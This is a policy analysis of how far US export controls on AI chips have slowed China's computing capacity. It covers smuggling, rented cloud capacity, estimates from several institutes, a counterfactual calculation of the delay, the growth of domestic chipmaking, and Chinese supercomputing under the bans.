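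Huang also argued that China already has enough computing power to build leading AI. He may be right, at least for some models. DeepSeek's disclosed training run for V3 would have taken less than two hours on all the chips in China. But this isn't evidence against the slowdown, because a country can have enough computing power for a particular model and still have much less than it would have had without the controls.

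Another objection is that Chinese companies might never have bought so many Huawei chips without the controls, so the controls caused some of the growth in domestic production. Any such gain should be counted against the capacity China lost to the controls, and its long-run size depends on how self-sufficient China becomes in chipmaking. In the short run, the controls have also limited Huawei's production, because American rules have kept it from using TSMC's best factories and buying Korean memory.

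### Have smuggling and renting filled it?

Smuggling is the weakest part of the case that the controls have slowed China's growth. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Its median is nearly 50 percent higher than ChinaTalk's. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to about 300,000, and Epoch AI thinks the true total is almost certainly higher, although courts haven't ruled on most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Transit trade can explain part of that difference, as it can for Taiwan.

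The official Chinese total, which came to 2.6 million H100e by September 2026, puts a loose upper limit on smuggling. ChinaTalk's estimates of legal and domestic chips, plus nine months of Huawei's 2026 output, come to about 2 million H100e, which leaves around 600,000 that could have been smuggled. Nanos and colleagues allege that 1.5 gigawatts of chips were smuggled, which would be between 1.2 and 2.1 million H100e. If so, at least half of the smuggled chips must be missing from the official total, or the estimates of legal and domestic chips are much too high. The first explanation is plausible, because owners of smuggled chips have a reason not to register them with a government monitoring platform.

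Renting could change the result more. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a possible range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The top figure is based on the capacity left over after American labs have rented what they use. It would mean that Chinese companies could use more than half of the world's AI computing power, and that the controls had not reduced the amount available to them. According to the post, a figure near the bottom is more likely if press reports are accurate. About 1 million is the better guess, though nobody has ruled out 2 or 3 million.

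The United States also enforced its controls less strictly than they were written. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, was under investigation for supplying American AI computing power to Chinese customers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that the Commerce Department paused the inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the Bureau of Industry and Security. The department added Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, after the reports became public. Smuggling and renting therefore count in assessing the controls as they were enforced, but they are a poor guide to what strict enforcement would achieve.

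### Were money, power or demand the tighter limits?

Apart from the controls, the strongest explanation for Chinese labs' shortage of computing power is limited capital. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Kyle Chan attributed the shortage to both. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Goldman Sachs forecast that all of China's cloud companies together would invest $70 billion in 2025, according to the Pinsker Centre's *The U.S. Can Win the AI Race*.

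The AI Futures Project's figures allow a rough split between the two causes. It cites reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025. It also tentatively estimates that computing power costs Chinese companies about 60 percent more than it would without the sanctions. Together these imply a gap of:

4 × 1.6 = 6.4

That is close to the published ratios. On this account, spending explains a factor of 4 and the controls a factor of 1.6, so with the same budgets and no controls, Chinese companies would have bought 60 percent more computing power.

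But the controls also hold down spending, because companies can't buy chips that nobody will sell them. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $35 billion of cut-down graphics cards in 2026, half of what Goldman Sachs forecast the whole industry would invest in a year. They would surely have spent more if they could have bought better chips. The factor of 1.6 is therefore best treated as a minimum, though American companies would have outspent Chinese ones by a wide margin even without the controls.

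Electricity is much less of a problem than chip supply. TIME reports that China has produced more energy than the United States since 2010, and describes chips as the bottleneck for Chinese AI. A million H200s would draw about 1.3 gigawatts before cooling, based on Nvidia's rated power for its servers, which is roughly the output of one large power station. Local grid connections can still delay a particular site, but more than a quarter of the country's data-centre racks are empty and could hold more chips.

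Whether China had enough computing capacity to meet demand depends on the year. In March 2025 ChinaTalk described a surplus of chips in China. Many companies that had rushed to train large models in 2023 had given up, and demand for running models was growing fast but hadn't absorbed the spare capacity. Chinese observers expected the surplus to end by the middle of that year, and it seems to have done so. In March 2026 Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, said the supply of computing power was insufficient. *A big lesson of my China visit*, published by Understanding AI in May 2026, describes shortages that were holding back Chinese AI companies.

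Low demand probably weakened the effect of the controls up to early 2025, when some Chinese owners couldn't find enough work for the chips they had. Even then, a company that wanted ten thousand H100s in one building could face a shortage, because many of the idle chips were in small local data centres.

### What the published estimates assume

No econometric study seems to have measured the effect of the controls on China's computing capacity, and one would be hard to do. Statisticians usually estimate the effect of a policy by comparing places it covers with similar places it doesn't, and no country resembles China closely enough in its size, its own chip industry and its demand for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 rules, so demand for chips rose sharply everywhere just as the controls began. The measure used in the official Chinese series also changed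 in early 2025. Instead, there are a handful of scenarios, mostly from researchers at institutes that favour tight controls.

| Estimate | Case | Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFP, October 2025 | No exports, no smuggling | US adds 31 times as much as China in 2026 | Chinese output worth about 630,000 H100e |
| | No exports, smuggling continues | 11 to 12 times | Smugglers take 4% of US-designed chips |
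| | China buys at its pre-2022 share | 3.3 to 4 times | China takes 26% of Nvidia's planned output |
| IFP, March 2026 | H200 exports at the legal limit | About 4 times China's domestic output for the year | Up to 1 million chips |
| IAPS, 2026 | H200 exports at the legal limit | Over 250% more processing power than the 2026 baseline | About 890,000 chips |
| Rhodium Group, December 2026 | Strict enforcement | Gap doubles from 6 to 12 times in 2027; 5 or 17 times in 2030 | No H200 licences; smuggling and remote access closed off |
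| | Deals with Beijing | Gap falls from 7 times in 2027 to 3 or 5 times in 2030 | Chinese companies rent through large American clouds |

IFP's 2025 scenarios come closest to measuring the controls' effect, though they cover only one year's additions and leave out rented capacity. China gains about 1.7 million H100e in 2026 in the smuggling scenario, and about 4.9 million in the scenario where it has its old 26 percent share of Nvidia's sales. On these figures, the controls cut China's additions that year to about a third of what they would have been. Without the controls, however, China's share of today's far larger AI chip market might well have been lower than 26 percent, because that figure is its share of all Nvidia's revenue from a period when the company still had a large business in gaming cards.

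The two H200 estimates depend heavily on what they compare the exports with. IFP derived the legal limit from Epoch AI's figures for past sales. Nvidia had sold about 2.1 million H200s, perhaps 75 percent of them for use in the United States, and the rule allows exports of half that number:

2.1 million × 0.75 × 0.5 ≈ 790,000 H200s

The limit is between 817,000 and 1 million after adding about 30,000 of a comparable AMD chip and allowing for errors. If a million H200s equal four years of Chinese output at the 2026 rate, China would produce only 250,000 H100e a year. SemiAnalysis had forecast about that much for Huawei before it became clear that half of Huawei's chips would not use high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI's later estimate for Huawei was 880,000, which would make a million H200s equal to slightly more than one year of its production.

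The same problem affects IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, which estimates that 890,000 H200s would raise China's processing power by more than 250 percent. That implies a baseline of under 356,000 H100e, which must be a forecast of new supply in 2026, because China's existing stock was about five times as large, at 1.8 million H100e. The same exports would have increased that stock by about 50 percent. That is still a large increase, and the exports would matter more to a single company. IAPS calculates that 280,000 H200s would give DeepSeek a cluster to match xAI's Colossus 2 data centre as it stood in March 2026.

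Both estimates are upper limits, and China has come nowhere near either. Nvidia had sold China only about 100,000 H200s by December. In practice, the American decision to allow H200 sales added around 5 percent to the computing capacity inside China.

Rhodium Group, a research firm, models future years rather than the effect of the controls since 2022. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power Chinese firms can use, including rented chips. If enforcement alone doubles the gap in 2027, about half of the computing power that Chinese firms would otherwise use that year must come from smuggling, renting and H200 licences. This is consistent with ChinaTalk's total, about half of which comes from smuggled and rented chips.

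By 2030, the gap depends as much on China's own chip production as on American policy. The table gives 17 and 5 for the strict case, and 5 and 3 for the other. In each pair, the first number presumably assumes a weak expansion of Chinese chipmaking and the second a strong one. If so, strict enforcement would make the gap more than three times as wide with a weak expansion, but only about 1.7 times as wide with a strong one. Rhodium Group expects an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two cases.

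### A worked counterfactual

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the share of Nvidia's chips that China would have bought. Start with the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025. Nvidia supplied more than 60 percent of world capacity, according to BestHub's summary, so take its part as 12 million. Assume that China would have bought 26 percent of those chips and made as many of its own as it did:

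Nvidia chips in China: 12 million × 0.26 ≈ 3.1 million H100e

with Chinese chips: 3.1 million + 0.9 million ≈ 4.0 million

ratio to the actual 1.8 million: 4.0 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 2.2

China would have had a little over twice the capacity on its own soil. To turn this into a delay, ask how long China needs to grow by that ratio:

delay in years = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

The official total rose from 1,590 to 2,592 EFLOPS in the first nine months of 2026, a period that excludes the suspicious jump at the end of 2025. This is an annual growth rate of 92 percent. At that rate, a ratio of 2.2 corresponds to a delay of ln 2.2 ÷ ln 1.92 = 0.79 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.2 years. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, and its last column compares the results with the 2.8 million H100e that Chinese companies can use, including rented chips.

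| China's share of Nvidia's chips | Capacity without controls (million H100e) | Ratio and delay, chips in China only | Ratio and delay, rented chips included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 2.5 | 1.4; 0.5 years | 0.9; no delay |
| 20% | 3.3 | 1.8; 0.9 years | 1.2; 0.2 years |
| 26% | 4.0 | 2.2; 1.2 years | 1.4; 0.5 years |

The break-even share is about 16 percent. If China would have bought less than that without the controls, smuggling and renting had fully made up for them by the end of 2025. Spending gives a hint of the true share. If Chinese companies had paid American prices for chips in 2025 and still spent a quarter as much as American companies, they would have bought about 18 percent of the world's AI computing power that year. That share of the whole stock is 3.6 million H100e, which falls between the table's last two rows.

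The controls appear to have left China with about half the domestic capacity it would otherwise have had, a delay of around a year. Counting rented chips, they probably set Chinese companies back by a few months. The delays would be about a quarter shorter at the 146 percent growth that the ministry reports. They would be longer if China keeps adding the same amount of capacity each year, because its percentage growth rate would then fall. The last column slightly understates the controls' effect because it assumes that Chinese companies would have rented nothing abroad if they could have bought chips freely, when some would have rented there to serve foreign users.

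The effect on the gap between the United States and China is larger. If Nvidia couldn't have made more chips, the extra 2.2 million H100e for China in the 26 percent case would have been taken from other buyers' supply, three quarters of it from buyers in the United States. The American total would have been about 13.3 million H100e instead of 15 million, which is 3.3 times the total inside China instead of 8 times.

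## Do the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency?

The estimate that the controls set China back by about a year assumes that Chinese companies would have made just as many AI chips without them. Some critics think they would have made far fewer, because Nvidia would have kept most of the customers. In that case the controls have set China back less than one would estimate from import figures alone, and they could eventually leave it with more computing capacity than free trade would have.

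### How losing imports could raise capacity later

Chinese companies that can't import Nvidia's chips buy from Huawei and its Chinese rivals instead. Those sales pay for research, and the customers' engineers find faults that the makers would have missed. Chinese chips, software and chipmaking tools improve until the domestic industry supplies more than imports would have.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has long complained that the controls will only push Chinese firms to innovate without Nvidia (Fortune, 2025). AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) quotes him as saying of the period before the controls, "we had about 95% market share, and so we were competing just fine". Huang now calls the Chinese competitors "giants", and has repeatedly said that Washington forced American companies to hand Huawei a $50 billion market, according to 劉 (2026) in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*.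 Huang is not a neutral source, because Nvidia lost those sales.

Some Washington think tanks agree. ITIF (2025) wrote that blocking the H20 "accelerates China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry" and leaves American firms with less money to reinvest. The second point now looks weak in Nvidia's case, since the company earned $107.6 billion from data centres in a single quarter of 2026, with only about 2 percent of it from licensed sales to China.

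CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives the most detailed version of the argument that they do. For decades the Chinese government pressed companies to buy Chinese chips, and they resisted because foreign ones were better. Subsidies had never given them a reason of their own to switch, but the controls did, because a company that relied on American chips could lose its supply overnight.

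### Have Chinese makers gained customers?

They have gained a great many. The table mostly uses figures from IDC, which counts chips or cards, not computing power.

| Period | Chinese makers' share of AI chips sold in China | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 15–17% | – |
| 2024 | 30% | 66% (Bernstein) |
| 2025 | 41% | 55% |
| First half of 2026 | 54–62% | 34% |

The 17 percent for 2023 is a Bernstein estimate cited by Forkast. Forkast also gives Nvidia's 2024 share as 39 percent, while other reports of Bernstein's work give 66 percent, but the 2023 figure is close enough to IDC's 15 percent to be credible. The range for 2026 is calculated by subtracting Nvidia's 34 percent and AMD's share from 100 percent, since AMD is the only other large foreign supplier. SemiWiki's *Beijing pushes domestic chips over foreign tech to cut dependence* puts AMD's share at 4 percent in 2025, and Bernstein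 forecast 12 percent for 2026.

That forecast, reported in TMTPost's *Nvidia Share of China AI‑Chip Market to Shrink to 8% by 2026* (2025), also predicted that Nvidia's share would fall to 8 percent. But IDC found that Nvidia still shipped 678,000 chips in six months. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC doesn't list the products or say whether they include the B200, which Nvidia can't legally sell in China. Licensed H200s had barely begun to arrive by July, so the total must consist mostly of weaker cards, smuggled chips or both. If even 100,000 of them were B200s, those alone would provide 250,000 H100e, about three quarters of the computing capacity of all the chips Huawei shipped in the same period.

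Even so, domestic chips now supply much of China's new capacity. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in the half-year. At the average performance in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, that is about 340,000 H100e. The official Chinese total rose by 600,000 H100e over the same six months, so Huawei's shipments equal more than half of the increase.

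Some of these customers came because of government pressure. Khaleej Times describes pressure on agencies and companies to adopt Chinese chips, and in 2024 the industry ministry reportedly told telecom operators to remove foreign chips from their networks by 2027. Such an order would probably have brought Huawei customers even without American controls, but Beijing might never have issued it if the controls hadn't existed.

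### A larger share of a market that hardly grew

A rising share doesn't show that China has more chips. IDC divides the market into graphics processors (GPUs), which include Nvidia's chips, and other AI accelerators, which include Huawei's. In the first half of 2026, shipments of the first group fell 26 percent to 991,000 and shipments of the second rose almost 80 percent to 1,016,000, as 劉 reports. Working back from those changes gives the total a year earlier:

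991,000 ÷ 0.74 + 1,016,000 ÷ 1.8 ≈ 1.90 million chips

Shipments totaled 2.01 million chips in 2026, up about 5 percent. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips and all other suppliers about 640,000 more, so most of the growth in Chinese sales replaced lost imports.

The Institute for Progress's scenarios for 2026 assume that Chinese chipmakers produce the same amount whether or not China can import freely. Their output is 37 percent of the computing power China gains if smuggling is the only source of foreign chips, but 13 percent if China buys its old share of Nvidia's chips. In these scenarios, the controls nearly triple the Chinese makers' share without increasing their output.

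That example leaves out the effect that Huang and CSIS describe, in which extra customers lead Chinese companies to make more chips. Extra customers probably did have this effect up to 2024, when Chinese buyers still preferred Nvidia and Huawei had to win them over. The effect is much less plausible now, because Huawei has admitted that it can't meet demand, and shortages of memory and probably wafers limit how many chips it can make. Its shipments rose from a little over 300,000 in the first half of 2025 to about 500,000 in the second, but then only to 572,000 in the first half of 2026. To reach the 1.5 million that Epoch AI expects for 2026, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half.

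The "domestic" share also includes many chips with foreign-made dies. TSMC's dies could have supplied every Ascend chip that Huawei sold in 2024 and 2025, so the rise from 15 to 41 percent shows that Chinese designers gained customers, but it is weak evidence that Chinese factories made more chips. The shares for 2026 and later will be better evidence of factory output because Huawei's stock of TSMC dies is running out.

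### Revenue and engineering feedback

Chinese chip designers are bringing in more revenue. Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026) reports that the company, which designs graphics chips, had revenue of 1.74 billion yuan ($257 million) in six months, more than in all of 2025, and nearly broke even. Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much about every five hours. Huawei is much larger, with an expected $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, but that is about a quarter of the $50 billion market that Huang says Nvidia had to give up. Much of that money did not go to China's chip industry, because Huawei didn't have enough chips to sell.

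The best evidence for the feedback step comes from software. For years Chinese developers avoided Ascend chips largely because they had written their programs for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. 东方财富网's *华为AI芯片中国市场出货量逼近英伟达* (2026) reports that at the end of September 2026 DeepSeek released open-source components for Ascend systems, which other companies can now build on. It also quotes Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip arm, as saying that software was a huge obstacle only two years earlier and that leading AI labs no longer value CUDA as they did. Huawei gains if people believe Liao, so the time DeepSeek's own engineers put into Ascend is more persuasive evidence.

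Shortages also help Chinese chipmakers. Managers at Biren, a smaller Chinese designer, said in May that cloud companies had become willing to test new domestic chips because they couldn't meet demand for AI services, and a Tencent executive promised in June to bring in more domestic chips. Export controls are one cause of the shortages, so this is the kind of feedback the argument predicts.

So far, mostly inference has moved to domestic chips. Li (2026) distinguishes it from training in the title *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Chinese state media make a similar distinction. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, quotes an analyst who expects the halt in H200 shipments to speed up the switch to domestic chips for running models. Another analyst, Xiang Ligang, thinks the gap between the best Chinese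 and American models could last "for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. The inference market is big enough to support an industry, but engineers learn less from inference about keeping tens of thousands of chips working together for weeks than they would from training.

### Chinese chipmaking tools

The clearest change after 2022 is in China's market for chipmaking equipment. CSIS puts Chinese firms' share of that market at 10 to 15 percent before the controls, after seven years of heavy state support. Their share reached 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 percent. Chinese firms now supply 40 percent of the domestic market for etching and thin-film deposition equipment.

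Subsidies alone can't easily explain such a sharp change, since they had been in place all along. However, CSIS thinks the gains probably come from tools for older processes. Its example is Naura, a Beijing toolmaker that reportedly supplies 60 percent of the furnaces for SMIC's 28-nanometre production. American limits on logic-chip plants apply only at 16 nanometres and below, so SMIC was presumably replacing equipment it could still have imported, either as a precaution or because Beijing wanted it to. This supports the idea that controls change behaviour well beyond the goods they cover.

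China's push for self-sufficiency hasn't yet produced many more AI chips. A plant is held back by the tool it can't replace. For SMIC that is the lithography machine, and China makes about five immersion scanners a year. Foreign toolmakers also told CSIS in 2025 that in many cases their sales to China were still rising, though more slowly than if Chinese plants weren't deliberately replacing American equipment.

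### What Beijing wanted before 2022

Defenders of the controls reply that China would have pursued chip self-sufficiency anyway. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank, calls it a myth that the controls caused China's chip drive. The timing supports this, since the drive began before the controls.

| Date | Policy or target |
|---|---|
| 2014 | A national investment fund begins to finance chip plants, toolmakers and designers |
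| 2015 | The Made in China 2025 programme; the wider chip effort aims for 70 percent of chips from Chinese makers by 2025 |
| October 2022 | The first of the American controls on AI chips |
| 2024 | Telecom operators reportedly told to remove foreign chips by 2027 |
| February 2025 | Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, tells Xi Jinping of a goal of over 70 percent self-sufficiency across the whole chip supply chain by 2028 |
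| October 2025 | The draft five-year plan aims for semiconductor self-sufficiency under a "new national system" |
| January 2026 | Zhejiang province plans home-grown chips at 7 to 3 nanometres within five years |

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports Ren's goal, and KrASIA's *Moore Threads and peers bring China AI chip independence closer* describes the draft plan. China has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the effort since 2014, nearly three times what the American CHIPS Act of 2022 authorised. The Heritage Foundation's *Supercharging China’s AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake* says it "strains credulity" to think Beijing would slow the programme if it could buy better American chips.

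This refutes the claim that the controls gave Beijing the idea of self-sufficiency, but not CSIS's argument that Beijing had the ambition and the money but couldn't get customers to cooperate. Chinese makers supplied only about 30 percent of the chips China used in 2025, against a target of 70 percent, so the original programme was not very successful on its own.

The reply is more convincing about the future. Once China began holding back H200s that the US had approved, the US could no longer take many customers away from Huawei by deciding to sell more chips. If the controls did speed up China's chip industry, lifting them now would do little to reverse that effect.

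### Restricting chips and restricting the means to make them

Washington restricts several kinds of goods, and each restriction helps one part of Chinese industry while hurting the part that uses its products.

| Restricted import | Who gains customers in China | Who loses supply in China |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Huawei, Cambricon and other designers | Cloud companies and AI labs |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT | Huawei |
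| Chipmaking tools | Naura and other toolmakers | SMIC and CXMT |

US export controls give Huawei a protected home market, but they also restrict its access to the best foreign factories, memory and tools, so it cannot make enough chips to meet demand there. If the United States banned only finished chips, Huawei could use those foreign suppliers to serve its home market, and the argument that the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency would be strong.

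AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) considers what would have happened without the tool controls. SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably bought many more. With state funding, it would likely have become the world's second-largest producer of advanced AI chips, after TSMC. CXMT would have found it easier to make good memory. The article relies partly on the figure of 200,000 Huawei chips for 2025, which now looks far too low, but the point about EUV doesn't depend on it.

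Older chips offer a comparison, because the controls mostly didn't cover the tools used to make them. According to CSIS, Chinese capacity for these chips grew four times faster than world demand between 2014 and 2025 and now makes up about half of the world's total. China has had far more success with these chips than with advanced ones, and most of it came before October 2022. The comparison is imperfect because older chips are easier to make, but China's factories expanded most where they could buy foreign tools, the opposite of what one would expect if tool controls sped up production.

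The two kinds of control can therefore have opposing effects on self-sufficiency and capacity. Without any controls, Huawei could have kept ordering its AI chips from TSMC, as it did in 2019. China would then have been less self-sufficient but had more chips.

### Why the answer depends on the date

In the short run, lost imports outweigh any gain in domestic production, because a ban stops shipments at once and a new chip plant takes years to build. One CSIS paper accepts that the controls slowed China at first but expects the advantage to be temporary. CSIS's earlier paper on the compute gap argues almost the opposite, that China can get by for now with smuggled, cut-down and domestic chips, but that these will not be enough if training a single leading model takes millions of chips by 2030. The two papers differ mainly over whether Chinese production can grow faster than the computing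 power that leading AI requires.

To outgrow the imports it replaced, the domestic industry has to exceed a volume that would itself have kept growing. Epoch AI's projections imply that Nvidia will make about 100 million H100e in 2028. If China bought 13 to 26 percent of that, the range used above to estimate the delay, it would import 13 to 26 million that year. In Epoch AI's most favourable scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million in 2030, which would only roughly match the lower end of that import range two years later.

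But China might have bought far less than that. The government's target for 2030 is a total stock of 9.9 million H100e, which requires adding about 1.7 million a year. If real demand is close to that, Chinese factories could replace the lost imports before 2030, and the argument would hold, but at a much lower level of output. The target is more likely a cautious minimum, which supports the sceptics.

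China's total stock of chips would also recover later than its annual supply. Operators keep servers for several years, so chips that China failed to import in 2025 will still be missing from its capacity around 2030.

The forecasts already differ enough for future data to test them. Morgan Stanley, cited by 东方财富网, expects China's self-sufficiency in AI chips to rise from 45 percent in 2026 to 68 percent in 2027, 77 percent in 2028 and 95 percent in 2030. It expects Chinese makers to ship 4.8 million AI chips in 2027, nearly three times IDC's count for 2025. The table lists the results that would support each side.

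| | If the controls raise capacity in the long run | If they mainly hold it down |
|---|---|---|
| Output in 2028 | Several million H100e from chips with Chinese memory | About 1 million, as Epoch AI projects for Huawei |
| Tools in 2028 | SMIC routinely uses Chinese scanners for advanced chips | Chinese firms lead in etching and deposition, but SMIC still depends on ASML |
| Training in 2028 | Leading labs choose Chinese chips for their largest models | They still prefer Nvidia, at home or abroad |
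| Output in 2030 | More than China would plausibly have imported, probably over 10 million H100e a year | A few million a year, even if nearly all chips sold in China are Chinese |
| Exports in 2030 | Large sales abroad after meeting demand at home | Few exports, because Chinese buyers take everything |

Morgan Stanley's figure of 95 percent self-sufficiency could come true in either column, since a country that imports no chips is fully self-sufficient however few it makes. Exports are a better indicator. As of mid-2025, AI Frontiers knew of only one announced deal to sell Huawei's AI chips abroad. It was for 3,000 chips for Malaysia, and the Malaysian government withdrew the announcement. Huang told the Senate in December 2026 that America is best served when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). Chinese chipmakers can't threaten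 that while they are unable to supply their own market.

China's subsidies would have produced some domestic chips without the controls, so large Chinese output in 2030 wouldn't prove that the controls caused it. Whether Chinese companies buy Chinese or Nvidia chips when they can choose will help to separate the two effects. Their reported orders for more than 2 million H200s suggest that many would still go back to Nvidia if the US and Chinese governments let them.

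## Supercomputing under export controls

Chinese supercomputing centres began replacing American chips before the country's AI companies did, because some centres lost access to them in 2015. In June 2026, LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen with a Chinese-designed processor, took first place in the TOP500 ranking. Lockwood (2026), a supercomputing engineer, concluded in *ISC'26 recap* that American bans had not stopped China from becoming a leader in supercomputing.

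Export controls affect supercomputers differently from AI chips. A country needs only a few supercomputers, and the buyers usually have state backing. A government that wants one for weapons research or weather forecasting can tolerate a manufacturing process that ruins nineteen dies out of twenty, while a company trying to sell a million AI chips can't. Supercomputers also do much of their work in 64-bit floating point (FP64), which AI chip designers have been cutting back. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, performs about 1.2 trillion FP64 operations a second, compared with 67 trillion for the H100.

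In HPL, or Linpack, the benchmark behind the ranking, a machine solves a huge system of linear equations. Solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations. LineShine solved 37.65 million equations in 16,181 seconds:

(2/3) × (3.765 × 10^7)^3 ≈ 3.56 × 10^22 operations

3.56 × 10^22 ÷ 16,181 ≈ 2.2 × 10^18 operations per second, or 2.2 EFLOPS

Two companion tests, HPCG and HPL-MxP, measure other abilities. HPCG solves equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero, so the processors spend most of their time waiting for memory, as they do in many real simulations. HPL-MxP is closer to AI work because it does most of the arithmetic at low precision before refining the answer.

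### The 2015 refusal and TaihuLight

Tianhe-2, a supercomputer in Guangzhou with Intel processors, had led the TOP500 ranking since 2013. In 2015 the US government refused to let Intel supply chips for an upgrade. It also put four institutions connected with the Tianhe machines on the Entity List, citing nuclear weapons work. The operators used a Chinese accelerator instead, and the upgraded Tianhe-2A reached 61.4 petaflops, nearly twice the old speed.

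In June 2016 Sunway TaihuLight, a new Chinese machine that used only Chinese-designed processors, took first place on the TOP500 list with 93 petaflops. Feldman (2016), in *China Races Ahead in TOP500 Supercomputer List, Ending US Supremacy*, reports that China also passed the United States that month in number of ranked systems and their combined speed.

The line of processors used in TaihuLight predates the Intel refusal, although the machine is often described as China's answer to it. An earlier Sunway machine had already used Chinese processors in 2011. TaihuLight appeared little more than a year after the refusal, and a new processor takes several years to design. The refusal may still have persuaded officials to rely more on this line of chips.

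TaihuLight was also much weaker than its rank suggested. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the TOP500, writes in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026) that it reached 0.37 petaflops on HPCG, or 0.3 percent of its theoretical peak, compared with 2.8 percent for Japan's Fugaku. TaihuLight had plenty of arithmetic capacity but too little memory bandwidth, a weakness that barely affects HPL scores.

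### Three routes to exascale

China then planned three exascale machines (able to sustain at least 1 EFLOPS at FP64), each with a different line of processors. One used Sunway chips, and another used Arm-based chips from the Chinese designer Phytium. The third, from the server maker Sugon, relied on technology licensed from the American company AMD, as The Next Platform's *Testing The Mettle Of The Top Supercomputing Iron On Earth* describes.

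The United States added Sugon, its chip supplier Hygon and three related organisations to the Entity List in June 2019. It added seven more in April 2021, including Phytium and the national supercomputing centres in Wuxi and Shenzhen. The South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place* reports at least twelve blacklisted supercomputing groups, which is consistent with this total.

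The second round of listings came too late to stop the Sunway and Phytium machines from reaching exascale. According to the trade publication The Next Platform, both had passed 1 EFLOPS on HPL in March 2021, a month before the listings. The first American exascale machine, Frontier, entered the ranking in 2022. The performance figures below for the two Chinese machines are estimates by David Kahaner of the Asian Technology Information Program, cited in Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers*.

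| Machine | Processors | Peak (EFLOPS) | Sustained (EFLOPS) | TOP500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway OceanLight | Sunway | 1.3 | 1.05 | Never ranked |
| Tianhe-3 | Phytium, with a Chinese accelerator | 1.7 | 1.3 | Never ranked |
| Sugon's exascale machine | Based on AMD technology | – | – | Only a small prototype, 127th in November 2022 |
| LineShine | LX2 | 2.74 | 2.198 | First in June and November 2026 |

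Sugon's machine, which depended most on American technology, seems to have done worst. Data Center Dynamics reports that a third exascale system probably started up in 2023, two years after the others, but doesn't identify it as Sugon's. If it is, the company's 2019 listing may have caused the delay, though ordinary engineering problems could also explain it.

The two successful machines didn't show that China could manufacture everything that went into them. TSMC made Phytium's chips until the 2021 listing, and The Next Platform wrote that year that China's main weakness was its lack of domestic advanced chip plants.

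### The supercomputer rule of October 2022

The Entity List restricts organisations by name, so a new buyer under a new name can avoid it for a while. The Bureau of Industry and Security's October 2022 rule instead applies to the machine. It defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflops at FP64, or 200 petaflops at FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet. Racks two metres high covering a 600-square-metre floor would take up about that volume.

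Exporters need a licence for any item subject to American export law if they know it is for a supercomputer in China. A foreign direct product rule also bars Taiwanese foundries from knowingly supplying processors for these machines. The rule formally covers chips that SMIC makes with American equipment too, but the US government has no practical way to enforce it inside a Chinese plant.

The thresholds were low. TaihuLight's peak had been 125 petaflops in 2016, and about 1,500 H100s would now be enough:

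100 × 10^15 ÷ (67 × 10^12) ≈ 1,500

Even H20 chips can form a cluster that qualifies as a supercomputer. Each performs about 44 trillion FP32 operations a second, so roughly 4,500 of them reach the second threshold. This helps explain how officials could cite a supercomputer risk when they restricted the H20, a chip designed for AI, in April 2025.

### When China stopped submitting results

Sources disagree about when China withdrew from the TOP500. Lockwood gives 2016, and insideHPC's *Trying to Read China's New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025) gives 2017. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* gives "around 2021", and Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) gives 2023.

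The two earliest dates can't be right for the country as a whole. TaihuLight entered in 2016 and was still first in 2017, but Tianhe-2A's upgraded result appeared in 2018, and new commercial systems continued to appear after that. The hardware site ServeTheHome found that Lenovo added eleven systems in June 2022, mostly parts of Chinese internet companies' clusters.

China withheld its leading machines from the TOP500 list starting in 2021. OceanLight and Tianhe-3 had benchmark results by March of that year, but neither appeared on the June or November list. The halt had begun by mid-2022, when a Chinese scientist told the South China Morning Post that the supercomputing institutions' submissions had "halted indefinitely". The 2023 date fits the commercial systems better, since China still had 134 entries in June 2023 but only 63 by November 2024.

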